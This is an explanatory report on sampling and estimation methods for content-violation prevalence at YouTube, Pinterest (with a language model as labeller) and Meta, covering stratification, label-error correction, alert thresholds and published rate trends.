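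Even so, a single day's estimate is imprecise, with a 95% margin of about 0.11 points either way on a rate of 0.20%. YouTube publishes quarterly figures, which average 91 daily estimates weighted by each day's views. If the days are independent and have similar numbers of views, the standard deviation falls from 0.054 points for a day to 0.054 / √91, or 0.0057 points, for the quarter, and the 95% margin falls to 0.011 points. The margins in Barnett's table of published rates are 0.010 points for each of the three quarters to March 2021 and 0.015 points for the two before, so his hypothetical population seems realistic enough.

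Barnett also tried nine strata instead of five, by splitting each of the four scored strata in two. He reports that this reduced the standard deviation by 4%, to 0.052, though without rounding the reduction is closer to 2%. Moving the boundary of the lowest-risk stratum did not help either. Liu adds that with fewer strata, videos are less likely to change stratum when YouTube retrains the classifier, so results from different versions are easier to combine.

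A better classifier would help more than extra strata. If it could pick out a tenth of the lowest-risk stratum's views that contained all of that stratum's violations, and YouTube made that tenth a separate stratum, the standard deviation would fall to about 0.035. With a useless classifier, every stratum would have the same violation rate, and the rule would sample each one in proportion to its views. YouTube would gain nothing from stratifying, but the estimate would still be unbiased.

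### Keeping low-risk views in the sample

Each day, YouTube recalculates the split from the violation rates that reviewers found in each stratum over the previous 90 days. Barnett suggests that YouTube consider using 30 days instead, because a 90-day average may be a poor guide to current rates when they are changing fast. Liu points out that uploaders who want to evade the rules may learn to make videos that the classifier scores as safe, which could cause such changes.

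An out-of-date split makes the estimate only slightly less precise. Suppose the violation rate in Barnett's lowest-risk stratum rises overnight from 0.05% to 0.2%, which raises the overall rate from 0.20% to 0.32%. On the first day, YouTube still uses the old split. Its estimate is unbiased because YouTube multiplies the newly measured rate in each stratum by that stratum's share of views. The old rates affect only how many views it draws from each stratum. The estimate's standard deviation is 0.086 percentage points, compared with 0.082 for the ideal new split.

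The main danger is that a stratum gets no sample at all. Liu points out that if past samples from a low-score stratum contain no violations, its estimated violation rate is zero, and the rule then allots it no views. Reviewers stop looking there, so no new data can correct the estimate if it is wrong.

This is unlikely to happen with the overall rate, because reviewers would find about 94 violations in the lowest-risk stratum of Barnett's population over 90 days. But if YouTube designed a sample for one policy that accounts for 1% of violations, spread across the strata like the rest, reviewers would find an average of about 0.9 in that stratum over the same period, with a 39% chance of finding none. If the stratum then dropped out, the estimate for that policy would leave out a fifth of its violations.

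Liu describes a protection called *defensive importance sampling*, which mixes the optimal sample with an ordinary random one. The auditor chooses a fraction λ, draws that fraction of the sample uniformly from all views, and allocates the rest by the square-root rule. Liu suggests a λ between 0.1 and 0.5. Every view's sampling rate is then at least λ times the uniform rate, so no violation can count for more than 1/λ times what it would in a uniform sample.

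With λ at 0.2, YouTube would draw 800 of its 4,000 views uniformly. About 640 of those would come from the lowest-risk stratum, even if the rule had allotted that stratum no views. In Barnett's population, where the rule works properly, the mixture would raise the standard deviation only from 0.0539 to 0.0543 points. With λ at 0.5, the standard deviation would be 0.056, still far below the 0.071 of a uniform sample. The loss of precision is so small that there seems to be little reason to leave out the uniform draws.

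Low-risk strata can also make confidence intervals too narrow. On about 35% of days, the sample from Barnett's lowest-risk stratum would contain no violations. The usual formula then treats that stratum's rate as if it were known to be exactly zero. Since the stratum contributes just over half of the true variance, the calculated standard error is about 30% too small. The estimate itself is also likely to be too low on those days.

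Liu found the same problem in simulations. In one with five strata and a setup similar to YouTube's, intervals based on the normal distribution performed poorly until the sample reached about 100,000. Liu prefers a *stratified Wilson interval*, which in effect adds imaginary cases to each stratum, so a count of zero no longer implies certainty. At 4,000 views a day, a quarterly sample is about 364,000 views, so the problem mainly affects daily figures and rates for single policies.

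### Verdicts that arrive late

Some sampled views still have no verdict when YouTube calculates the rate. Leaving them out biases the estimate unless they resemble the views that reviewers have already judged. Liu gives the example of violations that take longer to confirm because they need extra steps. Suppose reviewers have judged every harmless view but only four-fifths of the violations. The estimate is then 0.16% instead of 0.20%, an error nearly four times the quarterly margin. No formula can correct this error without the missing verdicts.

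A second bias arises when reviewers start with the highest scores, which is sensible if the aim is to remove bad videos quickly. Suppose they finish every stratum in Barnett's population except the lowest-risk one, where they review only half of the views. If YouTube weights each violation according to the planned split and divides the total by the number of views reviewed, its estimate is 0.24%. This estimate is biased because high-risk views make up more of the reviewed sample than the weights allow for.

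This error is easier to fix. YouTube can calculate the rate in each stratum from the reviewed views, then weight each rate by the stratum's share of all views. This again gives 0.20%, if the unreviewed views in each stratum are no more likely to violate than the reviewed ones. Liu calls this *post-stratification* and considers it the more robust choice even when that condition does not quite hold.

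The only remedy for the first bias is to wait, so YouTube doesn't use the verdicts until 14 days after the quarter ends. The wait also gives reviewers time to correct mistakes. In spring 2020 the wait was not enough, because COVID-19 had reduced the number of available reviewers and they could not review all the samples from the last two weeks of the first quarter and the first two weeks of the second. YouTube warns that the data for part of that time may not be representative.

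### What Barnett could and could not check

Barnett concluded that YouTube's method was "thoroughly sensible and statistically sound". He read internal documents and questioned the company's statisticians, data scientists and product managers. But he did not see the underlying data, the code or the programs that select the samples, and he did not assess the classifier or the quality of the reviewers' decisions.

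Google's funding matters little for his assessment of the allocation, because anyone can repeat the arithmetic, and doing so gives the same split of 4,000 views. His confidence in the reviewers is less well supported. He infers that errors are unlikely to be common from safeguards that YouTube has on paper, such as help from language experts and regular audits of reviewers' decisions. He also treats the small margins of error as evidence that the sampling succeeds, but a margin of error measures only chance variation in which views are sampled.

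His conclusion also gets the Violative View Rate wrong, understating it by a factor of 18. It gives about 0.01%, or one view in 10,000, but his own table gives 0.18% for the first quarter of 2021. The table lists 0.01 percentage points as the margin of error, so he probably mixed up the two columns.

### The published rates

Google's *Transparency Report* gives lower and upper bounds, as percentages of views, for each quarter from late 2017 to the end of 2024.

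| Year | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | | | | 0.63–0.72 |
| 2018 | 0.44–0.52 | 0.26–0.32 | 0.33–0.40 | 0.23–0.27 |
| 2019 | 0.19–0.23 | 0.20–0.22 | 0.16–0.18 | 0.16–0.18 |
| 2020 | 0.17–0.20 | 0.18–0.21 | 0.15–0.17 | 0.16–0.18 |
| 2021 | 0.16–0.18 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.09–0.11 | 0.12–0.14 |
| 2022 | 0.09–0.11 | 0.09–0.11 | 0.10–0.11 | 0.09–0.11 |
| 2023 | 0.08–0.10 | 0.09–0.10 | 0.10–0.11 | 0.11–0.12 |
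| 2024 | 0.12–0.13 | 0.09–0.11 | 0.10–0.11 | 0.08–0.09 |

Measured at the midpoints, the rate fell by 87% over seven years. YouTube attributes much of the fall up to 2020 to its investment in machine learning. The 2017 and 2018 figures are less comparable with the later ones because they cover only the last 28 days of each quarter, but that difference could hardly explain so large a drop. The absolute number of violative views can't be calculated from the rate because YouTube has never disclosed its total views, as CNET noted when the metric appeared. The last figure in the table is equivalent to 800,000 to 900,000 violative views in every billion.

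The strangest movement is in 2021, when the rate halved between the second and third quarters. The drop is more than ten times the standard error of the difference, so sampling error cannot explain it. The filter may have improved suddenly, or traffic, policy or the measurement itself may have changed. Google says that YouTube keeps improving its methodology and that the chart reflects the method in use at the time, but YouTube's public log of changes to its enforcement reports has no entry between June 2020 and September 2022. Something very likely changed that summer, but readers cannot tell from the series whether viewers were any better protected.

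The bounds also do not account for reviewers' mistakes, as YouTube acknowledges. At rates this low, false alarms matter as much as missed violations. If reviewers wrongly marked one in every 2,000 harmless views as a violation, they would add 0.05 percentage points to the estimate, about half of the published rate for 2022. Larger samples would narrow the interval but would not remove this error.

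A change of policy can raise the rate even if the filter and the videos stay the same. On 19 March 2025, YouTube tightened its rules on content that helps viewers reach online gambling sites Google has not approved. Other videos that show or promote online casinos may stay up with an age restriction, according to YouTube's *Singapore Code of Practice for Online Safety Transparency Report* (2025). These do not violate the Guidelines, so they should not count towards the rate. In June 2025, YouTube noted that the stricter policy had caused a "slight increase" in the Violative View Rate, but did not give a figure.

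If that note refers to the first quarter, the new rule applied to only 13 of its 90 days, so the quarterly average would greatly understate the rule's effect. A rise of 0.01 percentage points in that average would mean a rise of about 0.07 points during those 13 days, which would nearly double the rate of late 2024. A published rate can also move when a company changes how it enforces a policy, as Meta did in 2025. YouTube could separate the effect of a new rule from a change in the filter's performance by having reviewers judge the same sample under both the old and new policies, and publishing both rates for the quarter in which the rule changed.

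## Pinterest's daily audit with a language model as reviewer

Like YouTube, Pinterest, a site where people save and share images and videos called Pins, samples by risk, but it gives every Pin its own chance of selection instead of using five strata. A language model judges the sample, which makes the audit cheap enough to run every day. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. Pinterest had by then run it daily for over a year. They all work for Pinterest, and nobody outside the company has checked their results from live traffic.

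The audit estimates the daily prevalence of violations of each policy, weighted by views as YouTube's rate is. Dobi and colleagues report that this prevalence correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports, so those reports would have been a poor substitute for the audit.

### From the day's views to a rate

Each Pin that had at least one view that day gets a weight:

w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

C is the number of views and s is the risk score, which comes from the models Pinterest uses to enforce its policies. The exponents ν and γ control how much views and risk matter, and ε is a tiny constant that keeps every weight above zero. If a Pin has no score yet, Pinterest uses a typical one, such as the day's median. With ν = 1 and γ = 0, a Pin's chance of selection depends only on its views. With both exponents at 1, doubling the score doubles the chance.

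To draw m Pins, a program gives each Pin a random number U between 0 and 1, computes −ln(U)/w, where w is the Pin's weight, and keeps the m Pins with the smallest results. A Pin's result averages 1/w, so Pins with larger weights are more likely to be kept. The program reads the log once and holds only m Pins in memory, which helps when tens of millions of Pins get views in a day.

The language model then receives each sampled Pin's title and images or video frames, along with the policy text, and returns a verdict with a short reason. It judges more than a million items a day across all policies. Dobi and colleagues say it costs about 95% less than human labels. Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026) report in *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* that the model costs less than a thirtieth as much as the previous arrangement, in which three people judged each item and the majority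 decided.

Finally, Pinterest has to undo the uneven sampling. If p is a Pin's weight divided by the sum of all weights, and Y is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the estimated prevalence is

Σ(C × Y / p) / Σ(C / p),

where both sums run over the sampled Pins. This is the *Hansen–Hurwitz* ratio estimator, based on a 1943 paper by the statisticians Hansen and Hurwitz. Replacing C with a Pin's views from one country gives the rate for that country, so one sample can supply many breakdowns.

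The formula assumes that the program can draw the same Pin repeatedly, but the race selects each Pin at most once. The difference is negligible except for the most popular Pins. If a Pin would come up twice on average in repeated draws, the race selects it about 86% of the time, and the formula then counts only half its views, so on average it counts 43% of them. Pinterest saves the race's cut-off time, so it can calculate the actual chance of selection and use that instead.

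### An inaccurate risk score

Suppose four Pins get a total of 1,000 views in a day, and only Pin 4, which gets 100 of them, violates the policy. The true prevalence is 10%. The table shows how often each Pin would come up, on average, in 180 repeated draws with both exponents at 1 and ε small enough to ignore.

| Pin | Views | Accurate score | Draws | Misleading score | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
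| 1 | 400 | 0.1 | 40 | 0.1 | 40 |
| 2 | 300 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.1 | 30 |
| 3 | 200 | 0.1 | 20 | 0.5 | 100 |
| 4 (violates) | 100 | 0.9 | 90 | 0.1 | 10 |

With these exponents, C / p is proportional to 1/s, so each draw counts as 1 divided by the Pin's score. Under the accurate score, Pin 4 contributes 90 / 0.9 = 100 and the other three contribute 90 / 0.1 = 900, which gives a prevalence of 10%. Under the misleading score, Pin 4 contributes 10 / 0.1 = 100, Pins 1 and 2 contribute 700, and Pin 3 contributes 100 / 0.5 = 200, which again gives 10%. The score's mistakes cancel out because a score that makes a Pin five times as likely to be drawn also makes each of its draws count a fifth as much.

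The score's accuracy affects the estimate's precision. The standard deviation of the estimate is about 1.3 percentage points with the accurate score and 3.0 with the misleading one. Sampling by views alone would give 2.2, so a score that is misleading enough makes the estimate less precise than using no score.

The cancellation also requires every violating Pin to have a realistic chance of selection, and ε, which is one millionth in Pinterest's simulations, does little to ensure this. If the average score is 0.2, a Pin with a score of zero has 1/200,000 of the chance it would have in a sample weighted by views alone. Such a Pin would almost never be selected, although the estimate is still unbiased because the Pin would get an enormous weight if it were. Drawing part of the sample by views alone, as Liu recommends, would be much safer.

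Leipus (2026), in *Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence in Online Platforms*, simulated several combinations of classifier, sampling and human review. Targeted sampling, which relies more on the classifier, often reduced the variance substantially, but it could add bias when the classifier's error rates or thresholds did not suit the true prevalence.

Pinterest has a second method that does depend on the score. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) explains how Pinterest uses it to estimate prevalence in about 100 product experiments a day without labelling more Pins. Pinterest divides views into buckets by score, uses the daily audit to estimate what share of each bucket belongs to a category, and applies those shares to the mix of scores in each experiment.

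In one experiment, Pinterest removed high-scoring items in two categories from a feed. In labelled samples, prevalence fell by 0.70 percentage points in the first category and 0.31 in the second. The score-based method gave 1.03 and 0.49, overstating both effects by about half. Xu and colleagues say that all the method's estimates fell within the 95% intervals from the labelled samples, but one estimate, 0.87%, is outside its interval of 0.91% to 1.11%. The method may have overstated the effects because the filter used the same score. If users who like a category were shown more of its low-scoring items, the low buckets would contain more of that category than the site-wide shares imply. Across some 300 audits, the method's interval contained the labelled estimate 92% of the time, so the method is usually adequate, but it can't replace labels when the score is in doubt.

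### Choosing the exponents

Pinterest's team tested different values of γ on a simulated population of 300,000 items, about 0.5% of which violated the policy. For each value, they drew 500 samples of 10,000 items.

| γ | Effective sample size, as a share of labels | Width of the 95% interval, relative to γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.85 |
| 1 | 43% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1% | 2.9 |

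Moving from γ = 0 to γ = 1 narrowed the interval by about 46%, as the share of violations in the sample rose from 0.5% to 1.9%. At γ = 4 the share reached 20%, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1. It widened because a violation with a score of 0.1 then counts 4,096 times as much as one with the same number of views and a score of 0.8, so a few low-scoring items determine the result.

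A low *effective sample size* is a warning sign of this problem. The effective sample size is (Σa)² / Σa², where a = C / p is the weight of each sampled item. When all the weights are equal, it is the number of sampled items. At γ = 4, the 10,000 labels had an effective sample size of only about 100.

The effective sample size is a poor measure of precision, though. Dobi and colleagues give a rule of thumb in which the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the effective sample size. By that rule, the interval in their simulation should be about 1.5 times as wide at γ = 1 as at γ = 0, but it was 46% narrower. With the four Pins, too, the effective sample size is about 110 for the accurate score and 119 for the misleading one, although the misleading score more than doubles the standard deviation. The effective sample size depends on how unequal the weights are, not on how many violations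 the sample contains, so Pinterest also monitors the number of violations.

The best γ depends on how the score relates to the probability of a violation. If the two were equal, the square-root rule from YouTube's case would suggest γ = 0.5. But in the simulation, an item with a score of 0.4 has a 0.08% chance of being a violation, and one with a score of 0.8 has a 72% chance. Because risk rises so much faster than the score, a larger exponent works better. Another company would therefore need to test its own scores before copying γ = 1. Pinterest's rule is to use the smallest γ that yields enough violations while keeping the effective sample size comfortably high. It can also set ν below 1 if a few very popular Pins would otherwise dominate.

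On real traffic, weighting the sample by risk multiplied its share of violations by 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas. The gain in precision is probably smaller than these figures suggest. In the simulation, a sample with 3.8 times as many violations narrowed the interval only as much as 3.4 times as many labels would have. Pinterest doesn't publish the corresponding intervals for real traffic.

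Risk scores deteriorate as users post new kinds of material. The team simulated this by making the scores of violating and harmless items more alike. The interval widened by 27% when the scores were moderately degraded and by 63% when they were severely degraded, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value. Even the severely degraded scores gave a narrower interval than sampling by views alone, and the effective sample size did not fall in either case. When Pinterest replaces the scoring model, it checks that estimates based on the old and new scores agree to within sampling error, as they should.

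### Errors in the model's labels

Reweighting corrects for the risk score but not for the language model's verdicts. Let θ be the true prevalence, r the reviewer recall and f the *false positive rate*, the share of harmless views whose Pins the model marks as violating. The measured prevalence is then

r × θ + f × (1 − θ).

Suppose r is 90% and both f and θ are 0.1%. Out of a million views, 1,000 are of violating Pins, and the model flags 900 of them. It also wrongly flags 999 of the 999,000 harmless views. The measured rate is therefore 0.19%, which is 90% above the true rate, and more than half of the flagged views are harmless.

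The table keeps the same r and f and varies the true rate.

| True prevalence | Measured prevalence | Error | Share of marked views that are harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.6% | −8% | 2% |
| 1% | 1.0% | about 0 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 0.19% | +90% | 53% |
| 0.01% | 0.11% | +990% | 92% |

Poor recall can't distort the measured rate this much, because a model that misses a tenth of violations lowers the rate by a tenth at most. False positives add nearly 0.1 percentage points however rare violations are. At a true rate of 1%, the two errors cancel out. Pinterest keeps its rates for sensitive policies and the model's error rates on them confidential, so outsiders can't tell which row of the table its figures resemble.

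Label errors also distort trends. If the true rate halved from 0.1% to 0.05%, the measured rate would fall by only 24%, because most of the false positives would remain. If the false positive rate f rose from 0.10% to 0.15% while the site stayed the same, the measured rate would rise by 26%.

Solving the equation for θ gives the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

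θ = (measured rate − f) / (r − f).

Here that is (0.1899% − 0.1%) / (0.9 − 0.001), which is exactly 0.1%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the same formula for results from model reviewers.

Pinterest normally leaves its published metric uncorrected and monitors r and f instead. The team prefers this when f is far below the measured rate, since the correction then changes little. When f is a large part of the measured rate, the correction matters most but is also hardest to make. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

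[Var(measured rate) + θ² × Var(r) + (1 − θ)² × Var(f)] / (r − f)².

At a prevalence of 0.1%, θ² is one in a million, so uncertainty about r hardly matters, while uncertainty about f counts almost in full.

Suppose Pinterest estimates f by having people check 1,000 harmless Pins, sampled in proportion to views. On average, the model will have wrongly marked one of them. There is a 37% chance that it marked none, which makes the corrected rate 0.21%, further from the truth than the uncorrected one. There is a 26% chance that it marked two or more, which makes the corrected rate negative. With 100,000 harmless Pins, the uncertainty in f alone would still leave a margin of about 22% either way. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports a real case in which one of the two error rates was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

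Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends checking r − f, known as *Youden's J*, before trusting the correction, because dividing by a small J magnifies any error. This check helps identify a weak reviewer. In this example J is high, at 0.899, but the corrected rate is still unreliable because the correction subtracts an uncertain f from a measured rate that is hardly larger.

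Fiedler also shows that when a reviewer's accuracy differs between two groups, correcting both with the same error rates can make a comparison of them worse than leaving it uncorrected. The same would apply to comparing two weeks if the model's behaviour had changed in between.

An easier remedy is for people to recheck only the Pins that the model marked as violating. If they checked 500, chosen to represent the marked views, they would find that about 47% of those views were of real violations, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Multiplying 47% by the measured rate of 0.19% gives 0.09%, and dividing that by a recall of 90% gives 0.1%. The recall figure must still come from another source, but an error in it has a limited effect. If recall were really 80%, the corrected rate would be about 11% too low.

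### The smallest change that an alert can detect

A daily estimate is noisy, so Pinterest averages seven days and looks for changes between one week and another. If the daily estimates are independent with standard deviation σ, the difference between two weekly averages has a standard deviation of √(2/7) × σ. The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest true change that a test at the 5% significance level would detect 80% of the time:

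(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/7) × σ, or about 1.5σ.

The daily 95% margin is 1.96σ, so the minimum detectable effect is about three-quarters of that margin. Dobi and colleagues give typical figures for three policy areas, relative to each area's average rate.

| Policy area | Labels per day | Minimum detectable weekly change |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 | 6.0% |
| B | 100,000 | 6.5% |
| C | 10,000 | 5.0% |

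If the average rate in area A were 0.100%, Pinterest could detect a rise to 0.106%. Area C needs far fewer labels, presumably because violations are more common there or the risk score is better. Pinterest would need four times as many labels to halve the detectable change in any area.

Pinterest alerts an employee when a weekly change exceeds the minimum detectable effect of 6%. A true change of exactly 6% therefore triggers the alert only half the time, rather than 80%, because random error is as likely to push the measured change below the threshold as above it. Lowering the threshold to about 4.2% would raise that chance to 80%, but the alert would then go off in 5% of comparisons where nothing had changed. With the threshold at 6%, the false alarm rate is only about 0.5%, but a true change must reach about 7.8% to have an 80% chance of triggering the alert. That seems a reasonable trade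 if investigating an alert takes hours of staff time.

The daily estimates are not independent either, since the mix of topics shifts gradually and a popular Pin can appear in several consecutive samples. If the correlation were 0.5 between neighbouring days and halved with each further day, Area A's minimum detectable effect would be about 9%. Dobi and colleagues call their formula a best case and check it against past fluctuations.

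They also say that in many policy areas, sampling error causes less of the daily variation than labelling errors and changes in topic do. More labels would not reduce those, so an alert is only a reason to investigate. The team first needs to know whether a handful of Pins caused the change, and the software flags days when a few heavily weighted Pins dominate the estimate. In the simulated population with γ = 1, wrongly marking a single Pin with a score of 0.02 as violating would raise the day's estimate from 0.48% to 0.58%. That would add 3% to the weekly average, half the increase needed to trigger an alert in area A.

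Staff can also break the change down by country, part of the site or age of the content, and check whether the topics or risk scores have shifted. They can do this without drawing a new sample because Pinterest stores each day's sampled Pins, weights, labels and reasons, along with the versions of the policy, prompt and model. Policy experts examine popular Pins that the model keeps marking as violating. They may find that the policy is ambiguous and needs clarifying, or that users have discovered a new way to break it. If the model is wrong, they add the Pin to its test cases and revise the prompt.

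### Human checks on the model

Before Pinterest launches a metric, the model and its prompt must reach a minimum standard on a *gold set*, a collection of Pins labelled by the company's policy specialists. After launch, people review a random subset of the daily sample, and Pinterest periodically retests the model on updated gold sets.

Tian and colleagues describe two kinds of retest. Running the model on the newest gold-set items shows whether it labels new kinds of content accurately. Running the same model and prompt on an old version of the set should give the same results as before, so a significant change points to a technical fault or an altered model. When Pinterest changes a policy, specialists relabel the gold set under the new rules, which separates the effect of the new rules from any change in the model.

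Pinterest cannot take the f needed for the correction from the gold set, because the set deliberately over-represents rare and borderline content. On the set for adult content, Gemini 2.5 Pro with one prompt had a false positive rate 47.7 percentage points higher than a single non-expert reviewer's. If the model made mistakes as often on ordinary Pins, Pinterest would measure a prevalence of around 50%. Pinterest therefore estimates r and f from the daily items that people review, weighting those items by the same selection probabilities as in the audit.

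Dobi and colleagues claim that the model performs on a par with people, with accuracy within about 3.2% of human reviewers and an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) within about 0.5%. Both figures match the results for GPT-4.1 in Tian and colleagues' table, where that model's false positive rate is 20 percentage points higher than a single reviewer's. The model's higher recall makes up for these false alarms in the F1 score because the gold set contains roughly equal numbers of violating and harmless items. Higher recall does not make up for them when violations are rare.

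Tian and colleagues note that the production systems combine several models, so the comparison may be unfair to them. In a later test, the team took the majority verdict of three newer models. In one policy area, its false positive rate was 2.7 points lower than a single person's and its recall was 5.0 points lower. In another, its false positive rate was 0.6 points higher and its recall was 0.4 points lower. For the first area, the team had tuned the prompts to minimise false positives, which is the right priority when violations are rare. The later test is much better evidence that models can do the reviewing, although it still relies on Pinterest's own gold sets.

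### When the labelling model changes

AI companies regularly replace their models, and a new model may apply the same policy text differently. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested three such replacements by having the old and new models score the same machine-learning research proposals under the same instructions. The newer Qwen model's scores were about a third of a standard deviation higher than its predecessor's. The newer Gemma model was stricter than its predecessor on a specially constructed test set, but the difference on the wider pool was small enough to be chance.

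The newer Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, but it wrote a different, specific justification for each, so anyone who read a few of its answers would probably have noticed nothing wrong. The same model distinguished good from bad normally on a set of code reviews. Zhang and Yang suggest testing a replacement model with about 200 calls on known cases from the task it will perform. Their reviewers gave numerical scores rather than Pinterest's yes-or-no verdicts, but the result is a good reason to test a new model on the actual policy before relying on it.

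Pinterest uses a fixed version of a model where it can, but the model's behaviour may still change. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a model whose answers changed between June and August although its identifier stayed the same. One measure of bias halved while a related one did not change, so a single summary figure might not have shown the change.

Regularly retesting the reviewer model on a fixed set of human-labelled cases can show whether the model or the traffic has changed, because new traffic cannot affect old cases. Li (2026) built an alarm on this principle in *Who Drifted*. The alarm correctly attributed the change to the reviewer in all 60 runs when Li swapped one Gemini model for another, and in 110 of 120 runs when a stricter prompt also set off the main quality alarm.

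A fixed test set can detect large changes, but when violations are rare, a small change in f matters too. A rise from 0.10% to 0.15% would increase the measured rate by 26%, more than four times the change Pinterest aims to detect in area A. On 1,000 ordinary harmless Pins, the same rise would increase the expected number of false positives from 1 to 1.5, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A gold set full of borderline cases would produce more errors and might show that something had changed, but not how much the change affected the published rate.

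Pinterest can find out directly by having the old and new models label the same daily sample of 50,000 Pins and calculating the prevalence from each set of labels. Any difference must come from the labels, and people need to check only the Pins on which the models disagree. If the old model is no longer available, Pinterest can run the new one on a stored sample and compare its labels with the old ones.

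## Meta's published rates before and after its 2025 change in enforcement

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also publishes prevalence, the percentage of views that go to violating content. In January 2025 it deliberately made its filters more lenient. Its figures from before and after are limited evidence of how a more lenient filter affects prevalence, because over the same period Meta also rewrote one of its policies and changed how reviewers label the samples.

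### From a sample of views to a published range

Meta records a view when a post appears on someone's screen or when someone clicks to enlarge a photo or video. Its teams label a sample of views as violating or not, and judge the whole post even if the user saw only part of it. For some types of violation, they sample more heavily where violations are more likely, for instance in Groups rather than the main feed. Two people may label the same view, and a third settles any disagreement. The sample covers the parts of the two services that account for more than 90% of views, but not private messages.

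Meta publishes the result as a 95% range, such as 0.06% to 0.07%, or as an upper limit if violations are too rare for a range. It doesn't give sample sizes in its description of the method. A simple random sample would need about a million views, roughly 650 of them violating, to produce a range that narrow, though heavier sampling of risky areas should reduce the number of views needed.

The bullying rate includes only cases that reviewers can recognise without a deeper understanding of context. *Our Approach to Addressing Bullying and Harassment* (Davis and Bhattacharyya, 2021), which introduced the rate, describes context as critical to judging bullying. The rate therefore probably leaves out many of the cases that are hardest for a filter to classify.

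Facebook gives four reasons why people see violating content:

1. Facebook detects the post, or a user reports it, only after people have seen it.
2. People see the post while it waits for review.
3. Facebook reviews the post and wrongly leaves it up.
4. Nobody detects or reports the post.

The fourth is always a miss by the filter. The second and third are misses only if Facebook learned of the post from a user's report. If the filter flagged the post, and it then waited in a queue or a reviewer wrongly cleared it, the filter worked. The first can be a miss or just a late detection. Prevalence includes all four, so it can rise because reviewers are slow, even if the filter hasn't gotten worse.

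### What Meta changed in January 2025

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced the change on 7 January 2025. In a statement quoted in Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, he said that the filters had looked for any policy violation and would now focus on illegal content and severe violations. Meta would wait for someone to report lesser violations before acting on them. It would also require "much higher confidence" before the filters took content down.

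Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) gives the reason for the change. In December 2024 the company was removing millions of items a day, and it estimated that one or two in every ten of those actions may have been mistakes, excluding its response to large spam attacks. It switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others and sometimes required several layers of review before a removal. It said it would keep proactively hiding some less severe material, such as bullying, from teenagers.

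Meta also began using language models to take posts out of review queues when the models were highly confident that the posts were harmless. This adds another filter that can also miss harmful posts.

A change like this can raise the elusion rate much more than prevalence. Take the filter from the start of this report, which correctly flags 8,000 violations a day and misses 990. Suppose it stops flagging the less severe half of its usual catch, which consists of 4,000 violations and 1,000 harmless items. Misses rise to 4,990, the elusion rate goes from 0.1% to 0.5%, and recall falls from 89% to 44%. Suppose also that items normally get 100 views each, but users report the newly permitted violations quickly enough to hold them to 20. Prevalence then rises only from 0.10% to 0.18%. It would rise even less if hardly anybody saw those posts.

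### The figures from late 2024 to mid-2026

Meta shows its rates as charts on its website, but its written summaries give figures for only some of the changes. The table uses those figures, which are percentages of views. "Steady" means that Meta described its rates as generally stable and did not list the category as an exception.

| Quarter | Bullying, Facebook | Violent and graphic content, Facebook | Violent and graphic content, Instagram | Nudity and sexual activity, Facebook | Nudity and sexual activity, Instagram |
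|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07 | 0.06–0.07 | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| Q1 2025 | 0.07–0.08 | about 0.09 | steady | steady | steady |
| Q2 2025 | steady | up | steady | steady | up |
| Q3 2025 | up | up, to 0.19–0.20 | up | up | up, to 0.06–0.07 |
| Q4 2025 | steady | 0.15–0.16 | 0.09–0.10 | 0.10–0.11 | 0.09–0.11 |
| Q2 2026 | steady | 0.20–0.21 | 0.14–0.15 | 0.07–0.08 | steady |

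The next table gives Meta's explanations and its statements about mistaken removals. *Enforcement precision* is Meta's term for the percentage of removals that were correct.

| Period | Meta's explanation for the changes in prevalence | Mistaken removals |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | Bullying: a spike in sharing in March. Violent content: more sharing, and the effort to reduce mistakes | US mistakes down by half since Q4 2024 |
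| Q2 2025 | Violent content: changes made to reduce mistakes. Nudity on Instagram: better measurement | US mistakes down by more than 75% |
| Q3 2025 | All the rises: "largely" reviewer training and new review workflows | Precision above 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram |
| Q4 2025 | Violent content: adjustments to automated detection. Nudity on Instagram: reviewer training and workflows | Steady, except that a bug briefly more than doubled the number |
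| H1 2026 | Violent content: real-world events. Nudity on Facebook: language models that closed enforcement gaps | Precision about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram |

### Filter, traffic or reviewers

Bullying may have risen in early 2025, but the published ranges are weak evidence that it did. If Meta rounds both ends of each range to the nearest hundredth of a percentage point, the midpoint was between 0.060% and 0.070% in late 2024 and between 0.070% and 0.080% a quarter later. The increase could therefore be anywhere from close to zero to a third, before allowing for sampling error.

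By contrast, the rate of violent content on Facebook tripled between late 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, from about 0.065% to about 0.195%, which is too large a rise for rounding or sampling error to explain. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) says that the company's changes to reduce mistakes had increased the prevalence of this content, and that it had since taken steps to limit the increase. It is much less clear how much the more lenient filters contributed to the overall rise, because Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes the next increase largely to changes in how reviewers labelled the samples.

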